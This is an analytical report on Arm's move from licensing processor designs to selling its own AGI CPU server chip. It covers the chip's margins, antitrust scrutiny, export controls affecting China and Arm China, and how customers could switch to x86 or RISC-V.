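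Arm aims the chip at buyers that want Arm servers but do not design processors, and at AI companies that need a host for their accelerators. Arm (2026) told shareholders in May that OpenAI and the accelerator makers Cerebras, Positron and Rebellions were using the AGI CPU as a host. Supermicro, Lenovo and other manufacturers were taking orders for complete servers. Arm says, based on internal estimates, that a rack of these chips delivers more than twice the performance of an x86 rack.

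Stated demand for the chip has grown faster than supply. By May, Arm counted more than $2 billion of customer demand for the two financial years to March 2028, over twice the figure it gave at the launch. By July, it had secured enough manufacturing capacity for $1 billion and had delivered initial product to several customers. According to a summary of its November shareholder letter by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, Arm had purchase orders from several customers running through 2027 and was still expanding capacity. Arm was more confident than three months earlier of earning up to $2 billion from the chip over the two years.

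The letter gave January to March 2027 as the date for the first commercial deliveries, which Arm described as on schedule. Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*, had reported in July that Arm was preparing shipments by the end of 2026. The two dates could refer to different stages, such as leaving the factory and reaching a customer, but the later one means the AGI CPU has not yet taken significant revenue from other sellers of server chips.

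Arm expects the business to bring in about $15 billion a year by the financial year ending in March 2031, according to Converge Digest. That is three times the whole company's revenue in the year to March 2026.

### Why Arm would accept a lower margin

Once Arm has designed a core, licensing it to another customer costs very little. In the year to March 2026, Arm's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sold, was 97.5%. Designing the core is expensive, though, and Arm spent more than half of its revenue on research and development.

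| Period | Revenue | Royalties | Licensing and other | Research and development | Gross margin | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2026 | $4,920m | $2,613m | $2,307m | $2,776m | 97.5% | 18.3% |
| April–June 2026 | $1,289m | $715m | $574m | $838m | 97.2% | 7.1% |
| July–September 2026 | $1,443m | $670m | $773m | $857m | 97.1% | 13.9% |

A chip seller pays for manufacturing, packaging and testing, and can be left with unsold stock, so its gross margin is bound to be lower than a licensor's. But it earns that margin on the full price of the chip, whereas a licensor earns only a small percentage of the price.

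Suppose a server chip sells for $1,000, and take a 10% royalty and a 50% gross margin as illustrative figures. With the royalty, Arm receives $100 and keeps about $97 after direct costs. If Arm sells the chip itself, it keeps $500 after manufacturing and other direct costs, about five times as much gross profit. Even at a 10% margin, it would keep slightly more than it does from the royalty. But Arm also has to recover the cost of designing a whole chip rather than just the cores.

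The latest results show why Arm might want this extra income. Revenue in the September quarter rose 27% from a year earlier, but *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes most of the gain to licensing deals. Licensing revenue fluctuates with the timing of a few large contracts. Royalties are steadier, but they rose only 8%, to $670 million. *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%* (羅, 2026) reports that analysts had expected about $721 million. Data-centre royalties doubled, but high memory prices hurt the smartphone market, which Arm still depends on.

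Selling chips has also made Arm's licensing business harder for outsiders to follow. In July Arm stopped publishing the number of its Total Access and Flexible Access licences in its quarterly letters, saying these figures had become less relevant now that it sells chips. Arm will list chip sales separately in its accounts from the financial year that begins in April 2027.

### Competition with licensees

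Arm now has a motive to hinder its licensees, like the one that worried Britain's competition authority about NVIDIA in 2021, because it could earn more from selling its own chip than from a royalty on a rival's. With the illustrative numbers above, Arm would lose $97 for each sale it caused a licensee to lose and gain $500 each time the buyer chose an AGI CPU instead. It would make money overall if it won about one in five of the lost sales.

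Arm currently has a strong reason not to try. It collected $2.6 billion in royalties in its last financial year, while it has yet to deliver the AGI CPU commercially. If licensees stopped trusting Arm, they could move future products to x86 or RISC-V, and Arm would lose royalties from phones and cars as well as servers. This reason will weaken if Arm's chip sales grow to close to $15 billion a year.

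Licensees are exposed to competition from Arm to different degrees. NVIDIA sells its Vera processor in racks of 256, so it competes directly with Arm's AGI CPU, but it designs Vera's cores itself and holds a long licence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft mostly use their Arm processors in their own clouds and do not sell them as parts, but they could still lose some business. The software company SAP, for instance, is moving database and business applications first to Amazon's Graviton and then also to AGI CPUs in its own data centres. Companies that build server chips around Neoverse cores and sell them to others are the most exposed, because Arm supplies their chips' main component and now sells a competing chip that contains it.

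Arm replies that customers gain choice. They can license a core, license a larger subsystem or buy a finished chip, and their software runs on all three. This is true for a company like Cloudflare, which plans to deploy the AGI CPU in its large network. But it does not address the concern of a chip maker that needs its next Neoverse core as early as Arm's own chip team gets it.

Arm also cites support for its move into chips from more than 50 companies, including Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud, Microsoft and NVIDIA. This is some evidence in Arm's favor, since Google and Microsoft reportedly objected when NVIDIA tried to buy Arm. But all four need Arm's technology for current or future products, and they risk little by endorsing the move publicly. Their private statements to regulators would be better evidence.

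In March 2025, before the AGI CPU appeared, Qualcomm reportedly complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the European Commission and South Korea's Fair Trade Commission that Arm was restricting access to its technology after years of open licensing. Arm called the allegations a desperate attempt to gain an advantage in a commercial dispute. Korean officials reportedly inspected Arm's Seoul office that November. The European Commission must consider a complaint like Qualcomm's but does not have to open a formal investigation.

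The American inquiry became public in May 2026, two months after the chip launched. Bloomberg Law's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the FTC was examining whether Arm was illegally trying to monopolise parts of the semiconductor market. One question was whether Arm would refuse licences for processor designs or lower their quality.

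The October verdict gives the FTC some evidence on the second point, since a jury has now found that Arm broke its architecture licence with a company it competes with. That is not enough to prove a violation of competition law, because a breach of contract can harm one customer without reducing competition in the market. The FTC would also have to show that Arm has, or could gain, monopoly power in some part of the market. Arm could answer that server buyers can still choose Intel or AMD. The FTC would probably have to argue that companies which have already built their chips and software around Arm cannot switch to x86 soon enough for that option to protect them.

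## Export controls, China and the alternatives to Arm

British and US export rules can stop Arm from supplying a customer whatever the contract says, and they already limit what Arm sells in China. Chinese companies have therefore had to look for substitutes sooner than Western companies have.

### Why both British and US rules apply

Arm needs a licence from the British government to send certain technology abroad, even by email. Britain's list of controlled items largely follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries have agreed to control the same military and dual-use goods and know-how. Whether a processor design needs a licence depends mainly on its performance. Arm can usually send a design for a slow core to China without a licence, but it needs one for its fastest cores.

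US export rules apply to technology developed in the United States, whoever owns it and wherever it is now. They also apply to foreign technology with enough American content. For exports to China, the threshold is normally 25% of the value, counting only American content that would itself need a licence to go there. A British design worth $10 million would normally fall outside the rules if it contained $2 million of such content, but with $3 million the rules would apply to the whole design.

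The export rules for a core depend partly on where Arm's engineers designed it. Arm has a large design centre in Austin, Texas, and a core developed there can fall under US rules even though a company in Cambridge, England, owns it. The instruction set is separate work and can have a different origin. Arm also publishes its instruction-set manuals, and neither the US nor the UK normally restricts published information. A customer that designs its own cores is therefore less exposed to export rules than one that needs Arm's unpublished core designs.

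### Huawei in 2019

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything that falls under US export rules. According to an internal memo that the BBC reported on 22 May, Arm told its staff to suspend active contracts, support and pending business with Huawei, and said that its designs contained US-origin technology.

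Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, used Arm technology in its phone chips and had just launched Kunpeng 920, a server processor with cores it had designed itself. The suspension cut HiSilicon off from support and future technology but let it keep what it already had.

In October Arm told Reuters that a review had found version 8 of its architecture and the version that would follow to be of British origin, so it could keep supplying both to HiSilicon. The suspension had lasted about five months, which is short compared with the years it takes to design a processor. But the finding covered only the architectures, so a core designed in Austin could still have been of US origin.

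Huawei suffered much more from losing its manufacturer. In 2020 the United States extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei still had the right to design Arm processors, but it had nowhere to make advanced ones. It returned in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Some of the chip's cores were Huawei's own designs, but they still ran Arm's instruction set. In September 2025 Huawei announced another Arm-compatible server chip, the Kunpeng 950, which will have up to 192 cores and is planned for late 2026.

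Huawei's experience suggests that an architecture licensee with good engineers can keep designing chips for many years after its relationship with Arm is disrupted. It's weaker evidence about customers that rely on Arm's ready-made cores, because few of them could have designed replacements.

### The limit on Neoverse V cores

Arm sells its Neoverse cores in several classes. The V class is the fastest, and NVIDIA's Grace and Google's Axion use it. The N class is somewhat slower but uses less power and space.

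In December 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not offer V cores to Chinese customers, including Alibaba, because it did not expect Britain and the United States to approve the exports. If so, Chinese customers lost access without either government having to refuse a licence. Arm's 2023 listing prospectus confirmed that its fastest Neoverse processors exceeded both countries' performance thresholds and needed licences for China.

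One entry on the Wassenaar list covers know-how for cores that can produce more than four 64-bit floating-point results per cycle. The V2 core has four vector units, each handling two 64-bit numbers at once, so it can produce eight results. The N2 core has two such units and can produce four. These figures count a combined multiplication and addition as one result. Arm has not published its calculation, but the entry would explain why Arm treats the two classes of core differently.

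Alibaba already had a server chip, the Yitian 710, with 128 N2 cores. The limit therefore left Chinese customers with slower cores but did not prevent them from building Arm servers. They can make up much of the difference with more cores for work that divides easily, such as answering requests from many web users, but extra cores don't help a program whose steps have to run one after another.

Little had changed by 2026. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, Arm said that it needed export licences for certain processors and that the licences could be hard to get. It offered customers cores below the thresholds instead. It also said that its inability to sell the faster processors in China had not materially affected its business. Arm has an interest in reassuring investors, but the claim is plausible because most of its Chinese revenue has come from phones and other devices that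 don't need V cores.

### The AGI CPU in China

In July 2026, Arm's *Form 6-K* (2026) reported that the AGI CPU had gained "multiple customers in the US & China" but did not name them. At an event in China on 8 September, Arm presented two partners that would deploy the chip there: Lenovo and Volcano Engine, the cloud division of ByteDance. Arm declined to give details of the deals or a timetable, according to 财新网's *ARM的自研AI CPU获联想、字节跳动两大中国客户* (2026).

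Reports differ on whether Volcano Engine has launched its first product based on Arm's AGI CPU. 财新网 reported that it had already launched the product, a set of sandboxes, or isolated environments in which AI agents can run code. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Volcano Engine to bring Arm AGI CPU-powered agentic sandboxes to market* (2026) described the launch as planned. The second account fits better with the other evidence. A Volcano Engine manager spoke of an "early evaluation" of the chip, and 凤凰网 reported that Arm's first commercial deliveries are not due until early 2027.

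The AGI CPU has V3 cores (AsiaAI.FYI, *Arm's AGI CPU Architecture*, 2026), so its sale in China seems to conflict with the limit on V-class designs. The likely explanation is that export rules treat a finished chip differently from the know-how needed to design one. A buyer can run software on the V3 cores but does not receive the files needed to build or modify them. Intel and AMD have long sold fast server processors in China on the same basis.

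The AGI CPU probably falls below the separate US limits on finished AI chips. These limits are based on total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The October 2023 rules restrict some data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 and all that score at least 4,800. A V3 core should manage about 256 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers. At an assumed 3.5 billion cycles per second, 136 cores would perform about 122 trillion operations per second, which gives a score of just under 1,000. NVIDIA's H200 GPU scores nearly 16,000.

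This would mean Arm can sell the AGI CPU to many Chinese companies without a US licence, though not to those on the Entity List. This is an inference, because neither Arm's letter nor the two reports on the September event mention export licences.

Chinese customers also become easier to cut off when they buy chips instead of designs. A company that has licensed a core can keep making its chip for as long as its contract and manufacturer allow, whereas a new export rule could leave a buyer of the AGI CPU with only the chips already delivered.

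ByteDance hopes to have an alternative, a new CPU of its own, early in 2027 and is working with Qualcomm to speed up development and secure manufacturing capacity, according to Chen (2026) in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*. Chen does not say which instruction set it will use. If the chip uses the cores Qualcomm now makes for phones and laptops, it will still be an Arm chip, but ByteDance would no longer depend on Arm for finished processors.

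The Chinese government can stop a purchase too. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first H200s only after China approved the imports individually. Each company's US licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 GPUs, but most had to stay outside mainland China. In *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips*, James (2026) wrote that Qualcomm plans weaker accelerators that comply with US limits, but that Chinese officials are nudging its prospective buyers towards Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon. They have not put the same pressure on all CPU purchases, but they have told government bodies to move away from Intel and AMD processors.

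### Arm China

Arm reaches most Chinese customers through Arm China, a separate company that licenses Arm's technology there. In 2018 Arm sold 51% of it for $775 million to investors led by the Chinese private equity firm Hopu. Shortly before its own listing, Arm moved most of its remaining interest to SoftBank. A SoftBank company called Acetone now holds about 48% of Arm China, and Arm has a 10% non-voting stake in Acetone, which gives it an indirect interest in Arm China of just under 5%. Arm's *Description of Business and Summary of Significant Accounting Policies* treats Acetone as a financial investment, recorded at its estimated market value.

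SoftBank's 48% stake in Arm China is not a majority, and Arm told investors in 2025 that neither it nor SoftBank controlled Arm China's operations. In June 2020, Arm China's board voted 7–1 to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest involving an investment fund he had set up. Wu denied wrongdoing and refused to leave. He was still the company's registered legal representative and held its official seal, which Chinese companies use to sign contracts and deal with the authorities. Without the seal, even a large board majority could not easily enforce its decision.

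Wu stayed in charge for almost two years. In April 2022, while SoftBank was preparing to list Arm, the board appointed two new chief executives, and the authorities in Shenzhen registered one of them as legal representative. The change depended on local officials and left Arm China as independent of Arm as before. In its listing prospectus, Arm warned investors that it had had trouble getting payments and timely information from Arm China.

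Arm China supplied about 24% of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2023. In the quarter to June 2025 its share was 21%, up from 14% a year earlier, according to Statementdog's summary. A few large licences can change the share a lot in one quarter. For the year to March 2026, Arm counted both Arm China and SoftBank among the five customers that brought in 57% of its revenue.

If China provides about a fifth of Arm's revenue, losing that market would have cost Arm roughly $1 billion that year. Arm therefore has a strong commercial reason to keep supplying China and would probably resist wider export controls, though it would have to comply with them. If Arm China stopped paying or ignored its licence terms, Arm would have to rely on contracts and Chinese institutions to enforce its rights.

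### Existing designs and a company's own cores

A customer that lost access to Arm's new technology could first keep making its existing chips, as long as its licence survived and a factory would still produce them. Its software would not change, and the next batch could arrive on the usual manufacturing schedule. But the customer would gradually fall behind its rivals and might have to fix any newly discovered design fault without Arm's help.

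On its July 2026 results call, Arm reported that several existing customers, including some of the largest cloud companies and phone makers, had renewed long-term licences that secure access to its planned future products (FactSet, *Q1 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). These contracts help protect customers if Arm refuses to license to them for commercial reasons, but not if a government bans the exports.

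A company with an architecture licence could also design its own cores, as Huawei, NVIDIA and Qualcomm have done. A company starting without a core design team would need about four to six years to produce a finished chip, or less if it bought an existing team, as Qualcomm did with Nuvia.

### x86 as a substitute

For a Western cloud company, x86 is the quickest replacement for Arm. Intel and AMD sell finished chips, the software exists, and all the large clouds still run x86 servers. A company that has kept its programs working on both instruction sets could move many of them within days, if it had enough x86 servers.

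The main difficulty in replacing Arm servers could be finding enough x86 ones. Suppose that 60% of the servers the top cloud companies buy are Arm-based, close to Arm's forecast for 2026, and the rest are x86. If all these companies stopped buying Arm servers at once, Intel and AMD would have to supply processors for about two and a half times as many of their servers as before. They could not do that quickly. Even without such a shock, Intel had warned Chinese customers of waits of up to six months for some server processors, Reuters reported in February 2026. A single customer that lost access to Arm could find replacements much more easily than all of them could at once.

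NVIDIA is preparing an x86 option for its AI systems. In September 2025 it agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, which will build x86 data-centre processors that connect to NVIDIA's GPUs through NVIDIA's own high-speed link. That link is one of the main attractions of pairing the GPUs with Grace, NVIDIA's Arm-based processor. The Intel processors are not yet on the market, but the plan shows that the host processor in a tightly integrated AI server does not have to be Arm.

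x86 offers Chinese companies less security, because Intel and AMD are American and US rules apply to them directly. China has a domestic supplier in Hygon, which built its first processors on an AMD design licensed in 2016. The United States put Hygon on the Entity List in 2019, and AMD gave it no newer designs. Hygon has developed the technology further itself, so Chinese customers do have a local source of x86 servers. But they can't expect a local copy of AMD's latest chip.

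### RISC-V as a substitute

Of these options, only RISC-V has an instruction set that no company can refuse to license. The organisation that maintains RISC-V moved its legal base from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about trade restrictions. Some members of the US Congress have since urged the government to limit American work with China on RISC-V, but the published standard would be very hard to withdraw.

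However, a free instruction set does not come with a fast core. The best RISC-V server designs are private products, and export controls can apply to them and to the factories that make the chips. Sophgo, a Chinese company that sells a 64-core RISC-V server chip, went on the US Entity List in January 2025. Officials suspected that it had helped Huawei obtain chips from TSMC. Sophgo faced the same manufacturing problem as Huawei, even though no Arm licence was involved.

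China has supported RISC-V for several years. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads XiangShan, an open project to build high-performance cores, and Alibaba began delivering its C930 server core in 2025. In March of that year, Reuters reported that eight government bodies were drafting guidance to encourage RISC-V use nationwide. Public purchasing could give programmers a reason to adapt their software to RISC-V. For years, they had no such reason to adapt it to Arm servers.

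American chip companies have become more interested too:

- NVIDIA already uses small RISC-V cores to manage functions inside its GPUs. In July 2025 it said it would bring CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, to servers with RISC-V host processors.
- Qualcomm bought Ventana, a designer of RISC-V server cores, in December 2025. It still sells Arm chips, but it now has engineers who could help it leave.
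- Meta uses RISC-V cores in its own AI accelerators and moved in 2025 to buy the start-up Rivos, which was designing RISC-V chips for data centres. It also helped Arm develop the AGI CPU, so it has invested in both.

NVIDIA's decision to port CUDA to RISC-V probably matters most for AI servers, because without CUDA on the host, even a good RISC-V processor could not easily direct NVIDIA's GPUs. But RISC-V also needed competitive server chips, and those were still behind. By early 2026 no large cloud company had made RISC-V one of its main server platforms.

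Basic software has improved faster. In October 2024 the RISC-V organisation approved RVA23, a common set of features that operating systems can expect from a processor. Before that, a program built to use all the features of one RISC-V chip might not run on another. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, made RISC-V an officially supported platform in 2025. Ubuntu, another version, began to require RVA23 that October, when hardly any machine on sale met the standard. Companies could therefore prepare their software for the new chips before they could easily buy them.

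### How long a move would take

Programmers can start moving software to a new chip before the chip exists, so the two jobs can overlap. They can test programs in emulators, which imitate the new processor on an old one, and then on weaker chips with the same instruction set. If the chip takes three years and the software two, a well-planned move could take a little over three years instead of five. The estimates below assume that the customer has money, engineers and a willing manufacturer.

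| Option | Time to obtain chips | Time to move software | Who could still block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with an existing Arm chip | Normal manufacturing time | None | Arm, if the licence ends; the manufacturer |
| Design new Arm-compatible cores | 4–6 years from scratch | Little or none | Arm, if the licence ends; the manufacturer |
| Buy x86 chips | Weeks to months; longer in large volumes | Days if an x86 version is ready; otherwise months to years | Intel and AMD; the US government |
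| Build a chip with a bought RISC-V core | 2–3 years | Probably years for a large cloud company | The core's supplier; the manufacturer |
| Design a RISC-V core and chip | 4–6 years from scratch | Probably years for a large cloud company | The manufacturer |

The software estimates are the least certain. Google was still less than a third of the way through its move to Arm 19 months after it announced Axion, although Arm's server software was already mature. Coding agents are reducing the work of finding and fixing code that fails on a new processor. Google built one in 2025 to help adapt its programs to Arm, and today's agents are much more capable. But they can't recompile a commercial program whose owner keeps the source code secret.
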